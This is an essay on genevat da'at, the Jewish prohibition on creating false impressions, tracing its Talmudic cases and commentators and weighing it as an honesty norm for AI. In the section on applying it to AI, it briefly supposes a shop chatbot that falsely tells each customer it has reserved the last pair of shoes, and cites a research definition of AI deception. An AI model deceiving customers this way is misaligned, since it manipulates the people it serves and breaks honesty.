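# Genevat Da'at: The Jewish Ban on Creating False Impressions as an Honesty Standard for AI

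## What is genevat da'at?

Genevat da'at, Hebrew for "stealing the mind", is the prohibition in Jewish law on giving another person a false impression. The classic statement comes from Shmuel, a third-century Babylonian rabbi, and appears in the Talmud (Hullin 94a). The translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, reads, "It is prohibited to deceive people, and even to deceive a gentile." The Hebrew literally prohibits stealing the mind of "the creatures", an ordinary rabbinic word for people.

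An everyday case follows a few lines later, attributed to Rabbi Meir, who lived a century before Shmuel. He forbade a man to press his neighbour to come to dinner if the man knows that the neighbour will not eat with him. The host has told no lie, since an invitation does not assert anything, and the neighbour loses no money. But the neighbour goes away believing that the host wanted his company, and he feels thankful for it. This is unearned gratitude, meaning goodwill that a person feels only because of a false impression.

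The Hebrew term *genevat da'at* combines *genevah*, theft, and *da'at*, knowledge or mind. Sefaria's short lesson *Deception* explains the metaphor as the victim's loss of "a true picture of reality".

### Stealing the heart

Genevat da'at is a rabbinic term. The rabbis took their idea of mental theft from two biblical stories that use an older phrase, "stealing the heart".

The first is about Jacob and his father-in-law Laban, in Genesis 31. Jacob has worked for Laban for twenty years and no longer trusts him. While Laban is away shearing sheep, Jacob leaves with his wives, children and flocks. His wife Rachel steals the household idols of Laban, her father. In the next verse, Jacob "stole the heart of Laban the Aramean" by not telling him that he was fleeing. Reyburn and Fry, in *Translation commentary on Genesis 31:20*, a guide for Bible translators, point out that the Hebrew verb is the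 same in both verses, and they render the second use as "dupe", "trick" or "deceive". When Laban catches up with the family, he accuses Jacob of stealing both his heart and his gods.

The rabbis' phrase "stealing the mind" keeps the meaning of the Bible's "stealing the heart", because in biblical Hebrew people think with the heart and feel with the kidneys. The older Christian commentaries in OpenBible's *Genesis 31:20* agree that the heart is the seat of the intellect in this verse, and one of them compares a Greek phrase in Homer's *Iliad* that literally means "to steal the mind". To an English reader, a stolen heart suggests romance, an association that The JC's *And Jacob stole the heart of Laban the Aramean* (2018) traces to the ancient physician Galen, who placed thought in the brain and feeling in the heart.

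Commentators have explained Jacob's deception of Laban in different ways, and several of their explanations appear in English in hebrewbible.app's *Commentary for Genesis 31:20*. Three of them do not require Jacob to have lied. Radak, who wrote in Provence around 1200, attributed the deception to silence. Laban thought Jacob was still in town, and Jacob told him nothing false but withheld information that mattered. Sforno, in sixteenth-century Italy, thought Jacob also pretended not to have noticed Laban's hostility. The later commentary *Or HaChaim* suggests that Jacob may have asked Laban for permission to leave, which let Laban suppose there would be a proper farewell.

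The story is still an odd basis for a prohibition, because Genesis provides the vocabulary and an example of deceiving by silence but doesn't settle whether Jacob did wrong. Sforno thought Jacob acted purely out of necessity, to save himself, and the lesson on Sefaria says the deception may have been justified because Laban meant to hurt him.

The second story, in 2 Samuel 15, leaves less room for sympathy. Absalom, a son of King David, wants the throne. Early each morning he stands by the road to the city gate and stops everyone who is bringing a lawsuit to the king. He tells each man that his claim is just but that the king has appointed nobody to hear it, and says he wishes he were judge himself. If a man moves to bow, Absalom takes hold of him and kisses him. In this way he "stole the heart of the men of Israel", to translate the Hebrew literally. He then tells David that he has a vow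 to fulfil in Hebron, goes there, and starts a revolt. Two hundred men from Jerusalem go with him, knowing nothing of the plan.

In the Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law from about the year 200, the rabbis charged Absalom with stealing the hearts of his father, the court and Israel. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sotah.1.8*, the translator connects this wording with the verse about Jacob and Laban. The same passage includes a story of how Absalom fooled his father, David. He asked for a written order assigning two men to accompany him, and persuaded David to leave their names blank. He then used the order on two men at a time until he had two hundred. The order was genuine each time, but Absalom misled people by reusing it.

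Sefaria's *Stealing Hearts and Minds*, a collection of sources on the subject, includes a passage from the Tosefta, an early companion to the Mishnah, in which the rabbis list seven kinds of thief. The person who steals people's minds comes first. The host with the insincere invitation comes second, well ahead of the merchant with false measures. The rabbis quote the verse about Absalom and the men of Israel to show that misleading people is theft. They add that someone who steals minds would steal the mind of God if he could.

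### How halakhah works

Jewish law is called *halakhah* in Hebrew, a word related to walking. The American rabbi Daniel Nevins, in *Jewish Law*, calls "Jewish law" an imperfect translation because halakhah is also a way of "walking with God", with moral and spiritual aims that most legal systems do not have. This is one reason it can include a rule about dinner invitations. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Nevins (2019) notes that it is quite rare, even in Israel, for anyone to enforce halakhic rulings through government or police powers. Observant Jews follow them as a religious duty, and religious arguments occasionally influence civil law.

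Halakhah has developed in layers, and the rule about the invitation has passed through most of them. The first is the Torah, the five books of Moses. Next is the Talmud, which consists of the Mishnah and several centuries of debate about it. There are two Talmuds, the Jerusalem and the larger, more authoritative Babylonian, which includes Hullin. "The Talmud" on its own means the Babylonian. It records arguments more than it sets out laws. For instance, the editors admit that Shmuel never stated his famous rule outright. Others inferred it from a time he got angry with his attendant, and the editors ask whether he might have been angry about something else.

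The Talmud leaves much open, so later readers had to work out what it requires. Medieval commentators did this between the eleventh and fifteenth centuries: Rashi in northern France, the school of scholars after him whose notes are called Tosafot, and later Ritva in Spain and Meiri in Provence. Other scholars wrote codes, which set out the conclusions by subject and omit most of the debate. The most influential is the Shulchan Arukh, which Joseph Karo wrote in the sixteenth century. Chapter 228 of its civil-law section, Choshen Mishpat, includes Rabbi Meir's host in the same passage as the seller who must tell a buyer about a flaw in the goods, as Sefaria shows.

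New questions go to a rabbi or a committee, who reply with a responsum, a written answer that reasons from the earlier layers. In modern responsa on genevat da'at, rabbis have forbidden people to bid at an auction only to push up the price, even when the money goes to charity, and to mislead the government to win more funding for a school. Neither case is in the Talmud, so the rabbis had to decide whether the other bidder or the government official was in the same position as the neighbour who gets an empty invitation. Anyone who applies the rule to AI also has to argue by analogy.

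Halakhists also sort prohibitions by origin. The rabbis derive biblical prohibitions from the Torah, sometimes through extensive interpretation. They enacted rabbinic prohibitions on their own authority, often to keep people from breaking biblical ones. Both are binding, but biblical prohibitions are more serious. When it is unclear how a law applies, the general principle is to be strict if the law is biblical and lenient if it is rabbinic.

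In an example Nevins discusses from the laws of the Sabbath, a person who lifts an object, carries it from one domain to another and sets it down breaks biblical law. If he instead loads it onto a friend who is walking and takes it off at the other end, neither has performed the whole act, and only a rabbinic decree forbids it. If he uses a donkey instead of a friend, the act is permissible by the reasoning of Rav Pappa, a Talmudic sage. Authorities disagree about whether biblical law or only a rabbinic decree forbids genevat da'at. One commentator, cited in Sefaria's *The Art of the Steal*, counted what Absalom did as a breach of the commandment "You shall not steal".

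### Who rules on AI

No person or court can give a ruling on AI that binds all Jews. The main religious movements share the Talmud and most of the later literature, but they have separate institutions and differ over how much authority the inherited law has.

The Conservative movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards approved Nevins's responsum on AI in June 2019 by eighteen votes to none. The Reform rabbis of North America have their own responsa committee, under the Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR). CCAR's *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship* responds to a rabbi who asked whether he could take credit for prayers and poems he had made with AI. The committee said no, citing genevat da'at as one of its reasons. According to a note below the text, the published responsa do not necessarily reflect the CCAR's current policy, so even within one movement a responsum has less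 authority than a law.

Orthodox Judaism has no single committee that makes rules for all Orthodox Jews. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) describes a January 2026 meeting at which rabbis from the Haredi community, the strictest part of Orthodoxy, planned a communal fast against AI and discussed how to keep it out of schools and homes. Their decisions did not bind Haredi Jews elsewhere, and some Haredi groups mocked the attempted ban. Two months later the Orthodox Union, a large American organisation, released an app that uses AI to help people study Torah. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) reports that a Talmud instructor at Yeshiva University's rabbinical school criticised the app in a public talk. The article contrasts the Jewish response with that of the Catholic Church, where Pope Leo XIV had just issued a 42,000-word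 letter on AI. Sara Wolkenfeld, the chief learning officer of Sefaria, said that in the Jewish world "it's not clear whose job it is to think about this".

These Orthodox disputes are about study, piety and access to forbidden material. They have little to do with deception, and neither side's position in them is a ruling on it. A claim about what "Judaism" requires of an AI that misleads people describes what a particular rabbi or committee has argued from texts that the movements share.

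### Two kinds of honesty rule, and two questions about AI

A lie-based honesty norm forbids asserting what one believes to be false. An impression-based norm forbids causing false beliefs by any means, including true statements.

Genevat da'at is of the second kind, and so are some definitions of deception in AI research. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts one from Ward and colleagues with three conditions. A deceives B about a claim if A intentionally causes B's decision or action, B believes the claim and it is false, and A does not believe the claim is true. This definition doesn't require a lie, and the paper mentions true statements and strategic omission as ways of deceiving. Rabbi Meir's host meets the last two conditions. He fits the first less well, because the neighbour was going to refuse anyway and may do nothing differently. Rabbi Meir objected even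 though the offer may change only what the neighbour thinks of his host.

Applying genevat da'at to AI can mean two things. One is to ask what Jewish law requires of the people who make a system, offer it to the public or use it. Suppose that a shop's chatbot tells every customer that it has kept the last pair of shoes aside for him. The halakhic question is then what the shopkeeper or the company that built the chatbot may do, and they are responsible for the message much as they would be for a misleading sign in the window. Nevins's 2019 responsum for the Conservative movement places liability on "the person, not the machine". Nevins lists the designer, the manufacturer, the vendor and the user as candidates, and proposes holding liable whoever is most responsible for the specific action. That person can be hard to identify when a chatbot misleads a customer in a way that nobody planned.

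The other meaning concerns whether "do not create false impressions" would be a good rule for the AI's own conduct, whoever adopts it. A company could include the rule in its instructions for a model without having any Jewish employees or giving weight to Shmuel's opinion. AI companies have shown some interest in advice of this sort. Jewish Insider reports that Anthropic held a two-day meeting in the spring of 2026 with guests from several religious minorities, including Jews. A few months earlier, the company had published a long document on the values it wants its chatbot, Claude, to have. Nevins had already argued in 2019 that Judaism and other "wisdom traditions" ought to contribute to the general debate about how machines should behave, as they have in bioethics.

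The two questions can have different answers. A rabbi might excuse a shopkeeper for a misunderstanding that the customer could easily have avoided, while a company might still want its chatbot to correct such a misunderstanding, because the chatbot talks to far more people than any shopkeeper and can correct them with almost no effort. The two questions also depend on different kinds of argument. For anyone who accepts the authority of the Bible and the rabbis, the verse about Absalom is evidence on the first question, but it is evidence on the second only if the reasons for the rule also persuade people who don't accept that authority.

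## Which acts does the Talmud forbid?

Shmuel's rule appears in Hullin 94a as one answer to a question about a gift of meat. The editors of the Talmud followed it with older teachings about people who mislead their guests, friends and customers. The table lists the cases in the order they appear on the page, with the two versions of the ferry story in separate rows.

| What the deceiver does | What the other person wrongly believes | What someone gains or loses |
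|---|---|---|
| Sends a non-Jew a cut-up thigh that still contains the sciatic nerve | The sender prepared the meat for his own table | The sender gains extra gratitude |
| Gives a ferryman a non-kosher chicken as though it were kosher (Abaye's version) | The chicken is kosher | The ferryman gets a less valuable bird |
| Gives the ferryman diluted wine (Rava's version) | The wine is undiluted | The ferryman gets weaker wine |
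| Presses a friend to come to dinner, knowing he will refuse | The host wants his company | The host gains gratitude at no cost |
| Offers a friend many gifts, knowing he will refuse them | The giver is ready to part with them | The giver gains gratitude and keeps the gifts |
| Opens for a guest a wine barrel he has already sold to a shopkeeper | The host is sacrificing a barrel for him | The host gains gratitude for a loss he does not bear |
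| Offers a friend oil from an empty flask, knowing he will decline | The flask has oil in it | The host gains gratitude at no cost |
| Visits a mourner with a nearly empty wine jug, or one full of water | The visitor has brought a full jug of wine | The visitor gains credit, and the mourner gets little or no wine |
| Sells a sandal made from an animal that died naturally as though from a slaughtered one | The leather is of the better kind | The buyer gets worse leather, and perhaps poison |
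| Sends a friend a cask of wine with oil floating on top | The cask is full of oil | The friend makes plans that depend on the oil |
| Sells a non-Jew non-kosher meat as though it were kosher | The meat is kosher | The buyer gets less desirable meat |

### The cut thigh

Jews may not eat an animal's sciatic nerve, which runs down the thigh. The Mishnah lets a Jew send a non-Jew a whole thigh with the nerve still inside, because anyone can see whether it is there. The editors inferred that a Jew may not send a thigh cut into pieces. They then had to explain why this is forbidden, since a non-Jew may eat the nerve.

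Their first explanations are about other Jews. A Jew who saw the gift might assume that the sender had removed the nerve, then buy the meat from the recipient and eat something forbidden. Only the last explanation is about the recipient. He thinks his friend took the trouble to remove the nerve and gave away meat he could have eaten himself, so he is more grateful than he would be if he knew the truth. A note in the Soncino translation of *Chullin* calls this gratitude "falsely earned". The recipient has still received a gift, and the nerve makes no difference to him.

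A teaching further down the same page seems to permit exactly this gift. It lets a Jew send a non-Jew a thigh with the nerve inside, whether whole or cut. Kornfeld, in *Insights Into The Daily Daf*, sets out three ways of reconciling the texts:

- Rashi thought that they simply disagree, and that the lenient one concerns a private gift to someone's home.
- Tosafot suggested that the lenient text worries about misleading a non-Jew only in a sale, where he pays for meat he believes is kosher.
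- Rabbenu Tam, one of the leading scholars of Tosafot, thought that the giver in the strict text says something false about the meat and the giver in the lenient text says nothing.

If the second answer is correct, some of the rabbis quoted on this page did not apply the rule to gifts of this sort. Later law did apply it to gifts. Zimmerman cites one such ruling from the Shulchan Arukh in *Geneivat Daat*, a lesson for students at an Israeli yeshiva, and adds that people often want a present to look more expensive than it was.

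### Shmuel and the ferryman

Shmuel was crossing a river and told his attendant to give the ferryman something. The word he used could mean a fare or a gratuity. Sefaria translates it as "compensate", while Tzvee (2011), in *Talmud Bavli Hullin 94a b translation*, uses "tip". The attendant obeyed, and Shmuel got angry. The story does not include his reason, but Abaye and Rava, two Babylonian rabbis of the fourth century, each suggested one.

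Abaye said the attendant had given the ferryman a *tereifah* chicken and passed it off as kosher. A tereifah animal has a serious injury or defect that makes it non-kosher even when slaughtered correctly. The study questions on Dafyomi.co.il add that this bird must have been slaughtered, because nobody could pass off a bird that had died of its wound as a slaughtered one. My Jewish Learning's *Chullin 94* points out that the ferryman would have misjudged what his payment was worth, and would have had fewer customers if he tried to sell the bird.

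Rava said that the gift was wine. Shmuel had asked for an *anpaka*, a small cup generally used for undiluted wine, but the attendant served the ferryman diluted wine. In this version the attendant did not need to say anything, because the ferryman would have expected undiluted wine from the cup.

The editors then questioned whether the story proves that Shmuel objected to misleading the ferryman. If the gift was a chicken, he may have been angry that his attendant was keeping non-kosher food, which a Jew could have eaten by mistake. If it was wine, he may have been angry that the attendant had disobeyed him, since *anpaka* also means undiluted wine.

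Tosafot, in the translation on Dafyomi.co.il, considered whether Shmuel might have been angry even if deceiving non-Jews were permitted, because a Jew who overheard the chicken being called kosher might buy it from the ferryman. Tosafot replied that if such deception were permitted, any Jew who overheard the claim would know not to trust it and would not buy the chicken. So this reason for Shmuel's anger makes sense only if the deception was already forbidden. Rabbenu Tam did not think a bystander would be so suspicious. In his view, the story is evidence of a ban on deceiving non-Jews only if the attendant gave the ferryman the chicken in private, with nobody else there to mislead.

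These arguments are ingenious, but they don't remove the editors' doubts, because Shmuel could have been angry about the forbidden food even if nobody was watching. The story is therefore weak evidence for what he believed.

An older, anonymous teaching on the same page gives the prohibition better support. It forbids Jews to sell non-kosher meat to a non-Jew, both because he might resell it to a Jew and because the seller "misleads him". The teaching covers sales, not gifts, but it doesn't depend on guessing why Shmuel was angry. How far the law protects non-Jews is a larger dispute with its own literature.

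### Rabbi Meir's guests

Rabbi Meir's four cases are all about hospitality and gifts. Ten Minutes of Talmud (2016) says they concern emotions, relationships and reputation rather than money. The first is the insincere dinner invitation, which the host can make "with impunity", as Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Geneivat Da'at* puts it, because he will never have to cook the meal. My Jewish Learning says the invitation harms the neighbour, who no longer knows who really wants to spend time with him.

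Joshua Falk, who wrote a commentary on the Shulchan Arukh around 1600, thought that the rule still allows ordinary politeness. A Hebrew collection of sources, *חולין דף צ"ד, איסור גניבת דעת* (2026), includes his comment. Falk noticed that the text refers to *pressing* a friend and offering him *many* gifts, and concluded that only unusual insistence breaks the rule. A host may and should say "come and eat with me" once or twice, because a friend who got no invitation would feel slighted.

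In the second case, a man offers gifts that he knows his friend will refuse, so he looks generous but keeps everything. In a Hebrew essay on the prohibition, *איסור גניבת דעת*, Yechiel Lev (2022) takes this to mean setting out a lot of food for a guest who will not eat it.

Lev writes that a host would open a fresh, sealed barrel of wine in honour of an important guest. The wine tasted better than wine from a barrel that was already open, and the gesture was expensive because the host had to finish the rest before it spoiled. In Rabbi Meir's case, the host has already sold the barrel to a shopkeeper but still has it at home, and he would have to open it anyway to pour the wine into the shopkeeper's containers. The Soncino notes describe a slightly different arrangement, in which a household about to open a barrel would arrange for a shopkeeper to take whatever was left after the meal. In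 both versions the guest drinks good fresh wine and is mistaken only about what it costs his host.

In the last case, a host holds out an empty flask and tells his friend to rub himself with oil. The friend declines, as the host knew he would, and never finds out that the flask was empty.

The refused gifts and the sold barrel are also third and fourth in the Tosefta's list of seven thieves. Hebrewbible.app's *Tosefta for Proverbs 29:24* includes the list in English.

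### The mourner, the shoemaker and the cask

The other person's loss is easier to see in the remaining cases. Visitors to a house of mourning used to bring wine, which the people there drank while reciting blessings and words of comfort. The rabbis forbade visitors to bring a jug so empty that the wine sloshed in it, or to top up the jug with water. The mourner would think the visitor had brought a full jug of wine.

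The sandal is an ordinary consumer case. Leather from an animal that had died naturally was inferior, and the rabbis also worried that a snake might have killed the animal and left venom in the hide. They listed the deception and the danger as separate reasons, so a seller who passed off a safe sandal as one made from better leather would still break the rule.

The last teaching in this group forbids sending someone a cask of wine with oil floating on top. In the accompanying story, a man received such a cask, thought it was full of oil, and invited guests to share it. When they arrived, he found that it was wine and had nothing else to give them, and he killed himself out of shame. The text gives no motive for the sender, who may have wanted credit for a gift of oil or may not have thought about it at all. The harm came from the recipient acting on his false belief, which the guest with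 the barrel did not do.

### Deception without false sentences

None of the eleven cases, as the Talmud tells them, includes a false statement. The Talmud quotes only one deceiver, the host with the flask, who says "anoint yourself with oil". That is an offer, so it cannot be true or false, though it suggests that the flask has something in it. The insincere invitation works in the same way. The sold barrel, the rattling jug and the oil-topped cask require no words. The sellers of the sandal and the meat and the attendant with the chicken might have lied, but the text says only that they presented one thing as another.

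Some commentators read a spoken lie into cases where the Talmud mentions none. Rashi thought that the host with the barrel breaks the rule only if he tells the guest, "I am opening it for you", and that the meat seller says the animal was properly slaughtered. Rashi added these statements because the next page of the Talmud excuses a person whose listener misleads himself. Tosafot disagreed about the barrel because the text forbids opening it unless the host tells the guest about the sale, which implies that a host who says nothing is at fault. They added that silence is enough to break the rule here because the guest has no reason to suspect that the barrel has been sold.

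Tosafot's reading fits the wording better. But even on Rashi's reading, the rule cannot be just a ban on lying, because a person can bring a rattling jug to a mourner without saying anything false.

### When the act is allowed

The simplest way for a host to avoid breaking the rule is to tell the guest that the barrel is already sold. The host may then open it and pour the wine.

The editors found a second exception in the case of a respected rabbi, Rav Yehuda, who seemed to have broken the rule. When Ulla, a visiting scholar, came to his house, Rav Yehuda opened barrels for him that he had already sold. Either Rav Yehuda must have told Ulla about the sale, or Ulla was so dear to him that he would have opened even an unsold barrel for him.

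On the second answer, Ulla may still have falsely believed that his host would be left with a barrel of wine going sour. But he would have been right to conclude that Rav Yehuda valued him enough to bear that loss. Rav Yehuda had therefore earned his gratitude, although one of Ulla's reasons for it was wrong. This exception is easy to abuse, because only the host knows what he would have done, and he is tempted to think well of himself. Tosafot added the condition that Rav Yehuda really did open the barrels for Ulla.

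The third and most puzzling exception is for acts that honour someone. After the case of the empty flask, the Talmud says that the act is permitted if the host does it for the guest's honour. Rashi explained that the host wants other people to know how much he values his guest. The teaching about the mourner similarly permits the misleading jug if a *ḥever ir* is present. Most translators take this to mean a crowd. Rashi wrote that the visitor wants the crowd to see how important the mourner is, and a Soncino note gives the example of a visitor who cannot afford wine. The same note includes another reading, in which a *ḥever ir* is a local scholar whom the visitor wants to honour. On that reading, the visitor deceives the mourner for somebody else's benefit.

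If genevat da'at were simply a ban on causing false beliefs, an audience would make the act worse, because the onlookers as well as the guest would think there is oil in the flask. Zimmerman calls the exception "highly difficult" for a related reason. Jewish law forbids stealing even for the victim's own benefit, so if misleading someone is a kind of theft, it is unclear why a good motive should excuse it.

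Moses Sofer, a leading Hungarian rabbi of the early nineteenth century, raised the same objection, which appears in the Hebrew collection. He answered that a person who loses property is distressed at least for a while, even if the thief means to pay him back double, whereas a guest who receives an honour feels no distress. But this reasoning would also permit the insincere invitation that Rabbi Meir forbade, since the neighbour who gets it isn't distressed either and may be delighted.

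Zimmerman offers two better explanations of why the host is innocent. One is that the wrong lies in collecting unearned gratitude, and the guest does owe the host thanks for honouring him, though not for the oil. The other is that the wrong lies in feigning regard, and the host's regard is real. Under either explanation, the law tolerates the guest's false belief about the oil because he is right about the more important matter of the host's respect for him.

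Asher Weiss, a contemporary Israeli rabbi whose discussion is in the same Hebrew collection, drew a broader conclusion. He thought the prohibition depends on intending to deceive someone to win undeserved goodwill, and that the honour exception seems to show that a person who means to benefit his friend does not break it. Other authorities have made similar allowances. Kornfeld cites one who permits a person to give an enemy a false impression in order to make peace. Lev quotes a ruling that lets rabbinical judges who reach a decision immediately go on pretending to confer, to spare the loser distress and keep him from unfairly suspecting them of carelessness.

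The judges also protect their own reputation, which shows how much a general exception for good intentions could excuse. The Talmud's exception is narrower. It permits these gestures for the sake of someone's honour, and it appears only in the teachings about hosts and mourners. The teachings about the sandal, the oil-topped cask and the sale of meat contain no such exception, and a shoemaker could hardly claim to honour a customer by passing off bad leather as good. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, left the honour exception out of his summary of these cases. Joseph Karo wrote that the omission surprised him, and he included the exception in the Shulchan Arukh.

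### A working test

The cases have enough in common to supply a working test. A person commits genevat da'at, on the pattern of Hullin 94a, when four things are true:

1. He leads someone to a false belief, whether by words, gestures, objects or silence.
2. The belief is about what he has done or would do for that person, or about the quality of what he is giving or selling.
3. He knows the truth, and the other person has no good reason to suspect it.
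4. He gets thanks, credit or money that he would not have got if the other person had known the truth, or the other person relies on the belief and suffers for it.

A person does not break the ban if he corrects the false belief in time, or if he would have done the same thing for the other person even at a real loss to himself. In social gestures, though not in sales, the act may also be allowed if he means to honour the other person in public.

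Lev quotes a modern ruling that applies the test to a broker who is too embarrassed to charge his friends a commission openly and instead gives them a higher price that includes it. Yisrael Yaakov Fischer, a senior rabbinical judge in Jerusalem, said that this was genevat da'at, because the buyer thinks the broker has waived the fee as a favour. He also suspected that it was partly ordinary theft, since many brokers reduce their commission when a client bargains, and this client never gets the chance. The buyer is in much the same position as the guest with the barrel, except that he also pays a hidden commission.

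The third condition is the least certain. Rabbi Meir specifies that the host *knows* his friend will refuse, and Weiss requires an intention to deceive. Lev defines genevat da'at more broadly, as causing another person to think something mistaken, whether deliberately or in good faith. Weiss and Lev would therefore disagree about whether a man committed genevat da'at if he sent his friend the oil-topped cask without noticing how it looked. The Talmud forbids sending such a cask and describes what happened to a man who received one, but it doesn't say what the sender intended.

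## What makes a false impression wrong?

Medieval authorities agreed that the host with the sold barrel does wrong, even though his guest loses nothing. They disagreed about which commandment he breaks and whether the ban is biblical or rabbinic. Their reasons matter most for deceptions that leave nobody worse off, because it is hard to see what the deceiver has stolen.

### Is it theft?

Ritva reported a view from the school of Tosafot that takes the word "stealing" literally and treats the ban as biblical. The argument, included in the Hebrew collection of sources on Hullin 94a, is based on Leviticus 19:11: "You shall not steal; you shall not deal deceitfully or falsely with one another." Ritva admitted that the biblical term for deception is "stealing the heart," never just "stealing." But the object of the theft is not specified in this verse, so he read it as covering minds as well as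 money.

Moses of Coucy, a thirteenth-century French rabbi, also discussed genevat da'at under "You shall not steal" in his code of the commandments, the Semag (Hebrew text in Sefaria's *Geneivas Daas*). He and Ritva cited the Tosefta's list of seven thieves (Bava Kamma 7:3) but quoted it as a list of three. The difference doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the word "thief".

Eliezer of Metz, the twelfth-century author of the Yereim, thought the severity of Absalom's punishment showed that his offence was biblical. According to the Talmud, Absalom died with three spears in his heart because he had stolen three hearts. Eliezer claimed this biblical status only for deception "in matters of money", a limit that fits his example badly because Absalom was trying to take the throne.

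A more general objection to calling a false impression theft is that a thief has to give back what he took, while a host who makes an insincere invitation has nothing to return. The Mekhilta, an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, includes the same list of seven thieves in a passage on the law that a thief pays double (Sefaria). But Yirmiyohu Kaganoff, an Orthodox rabbi, points out that genevat da'at on its own requires no repayment, though a customer who has been overcharged may be entitled to a refund.

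One answer, which Lev quotes from the contemporary rabbi Naftali Nussbaum, is that a person who is grateful by mistake may later spend money to return the favour, which makes the deception "something like theft". This argument explains why it is wrong to deceive a guest who later sends a present, but not one who never returns the favour.

A better answer is that theft in Jewish law doesn't always require a loss. The Semag defines a thief as someone who takes property secretly, unlike a robber, who takes it openly. It also quotes an early rabbi, Ben Bag Bag, who said a man must not sneak his own belongings out of someone else's house, but should instead "break his teeth" and announce that he is taking what is his. The other man had no right to the belongings, so only the stealth makes this stealing. Zimmerman cites a later commentary, the Minchat Chinukh, which traces the whole ban on theft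 to the thief's bad character. Zimmerman suggests that stealing someone's mind might even be the purest form of theft.

If that is correct, the theft account covers harmless deceptions too. But it does so by treating theft as a kind of deception, and it no longer explains why deception is wrong.

### Other sources for the ban

The Semak, a shorter thirteenth-century code by Isaac of Corbeil, says the ban is rabbinic. Isaac discussed genevat da'at in his entry on stealing money (number 262) and called it "another theft", one that the Sages forbade. He therefore agreed with Ritva that it is a kind of theft, and disagreed only about who had prohibited it. Moshe Taragin, who wrote Yeshivat Har Etzion's essay on the subject, supposes that Isaac thought of it as separate from theft and concerned with good character, but the entry, which Taragin cites as number 161, does not support this.

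Taragin's suggestion fits Maimonides better. Maimonides put the cases of the host and the sandal in his laws of character, next to the rule that a person should not say one thing and think another. He returned to deception in his laws of sales. Asher Weiss concluded that Maimonides had two rules in mind, one about personal integrity and one about fair dealing.

Rabbenu Yonah, a thirteenth-century Spanish moralist, classed genevat da'at as falsehood. His example is a man who falsely claims to have done someone a favour or spoken well of him. He wrote that the sages considered this worse than robbing a non-Jew, because truthfulness is one of the "foundations of the soul". In the twentieth century the Chazon Ish, a leading Orthodox authority in Israel, wrote similarly that even a harmless lie is hateful, and that deceit intended to mislead someone is twice as bad.

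Rabbenu Yonah's example is a spoken lie, but the Talmud's cases do not require one. The obvious biblical source is "Keep far from a false matter" (Exodus 23:7), a verse that goes on to speak of killing the innocent. For that reason the Yereim, in a passage that Sefaria includes, says that the Torah does not forbid a lie that leads to no harm. So even if genevat da'at is a kind of falsehood, it doesn't follow that the Torah forbids the harmless cases.

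Sforno, commenting on Leviticus 25:17, included *genevat da'at* ("stealing minds") in the ban on wronging people with words. The Mishnah's examples of this include asking the price of something you don't intend to buy and reminding a penitent of his past. *Sefer Hasidim*, a medieval work of German Jewish piety quoted in Sefaria's *Genevat Da'at*, applies the same ban to a merchant who pretends his goods are for sale so that buyers don't look elsewhere. The victims in these cases suffer disappointment, shame or inconvenience. A neighbour who gets an insincere dinner invitation may enjoy it, so his case fits less well. Sforno probably did not mean this as a complete explanation, because his comment on the Ten Commandments, also on Sefaria, lists stealing minds under "You shall not steal".

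Shneur Zalman of Liadi, who founded the Chabad movement in the eighteenth century, divided cases of deception by whether the victim loses money. In his code, translated by Chabad.org as *The Rules Governing Unfair Gain and Deception*, a seller who hides a defect is in effect stealing the buyer's money and breaks biblical law. Someone who deceives a person without causing him a loss breaks only rabbinic law.

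Kaganoff writes that most medieval authorities appear to have considered the ban biblical. That may be true, but the Yereim made the claim only about money, so we can't assume that all of these authorities thought a false dinner invitation breaks biblical law.

### Gratitude or misrepresentation

The commentators also gave different explanations of what the deceiver does wrong. Rashi repeatedly explained that the other person will feel grateful for nothing. Meiri wrote instead that the person is mistaken about the deceiver's intentions, and thinks he is being honoured when he isn't. Zimmerman tentatively suggests that this is a real disagreement. For Rashi, the host has taken the guest's thanks, while for Meiri it is enough that he has misrepresented himself.

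Shneur Zalman worked out Rashi's explanation in the most detail. In his code, he asks whether the thanks for each gesture would be deserved, and willingness alone is not enough to earn them. A host may keep pressing a friend to stay for dinner, even if the friend is certain to refuse, as long as he would be just as insistent with a friend who might accept. His offer is real, and only the friend's reluctance prevents the meal. But a host may not offer oil from an empty flask, even if he would gladly have given his friend oil, because he has none to give. Nor may a visitor take an empty container to a mourner who already has plenty of food. Even if he would have brought food had the mourner needed it, the mourner will thank him for food he did not bring.

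This is a careful account of hospitality, but even Rashi probably didn't think gratitude was the whole explanation. Taragin discusses a story in the Talmud (Bava Batra 10b) in which a foreign ruler sent money for poor Jews, and Rava accepted it and gave it to poor non-Jews. Rashi asked why this was not genevat da'at, and answered that people knew the Jewish community supported non-Jews as well. The ruler, who might have been misled, was owed thanks for his gift. If Rashi had thought the offence was only getting undeserved gratitude, he would have had little reason to ask.

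### Cases where nobody loses money

Four cases help distinguish the accounts. In the table, "permitted" means only that the act would not be genevat da'at. It might still be wrong for another reason.

| Case | If the wrong is taking money | If it is taking gratitude | If it is misrepresentation | If it is hurting people with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling poor leather as good leather, but at the price of poor leather | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted, unless the buyer is upset |
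| Making a gift look more expensive than it was | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Suing for a debt that does not exist, to make the defendant swear an oath | Permitted, unless he pays to avoid swearing | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Passing off a magic trick as real | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

Joel Sirkes, a seventeenth-century Polish authority known as the Bach, considered a variation on the Talmud's sandal case in which the seller lies about the leather but charges only what it is worth. The buyer gets his money's worth and has no reason to feel grateful for an ordinary purchase, but Taragin reports that the Bach prohibited the sale anyway. Later authorities ruled similarly. The Kitzur Shulchan Arukh, a popular nineteenth-century digest quoted in Aspaqlaria's *Qitzur Shulchan Arukh* (2009), requires a seller to disclose a defect even when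 the price is fair. Kaganoff says that a shopkeeper may not call his normal price a bargain.

The deceived person may still have lost something. Weg's *What Constitutes Geneivas Da'as?* discusses a shop that sells a refurbished item as new at a reduced price, and notes that the buyer might not have bought it if he had known it was refurbished. He would then have lost the chance to keep his money or spend it on something else. But a buyer who would have bought it anyway hasn't lost that chance, and neither the Bach nor the Kitzur, as quoted, makes an exception for him.

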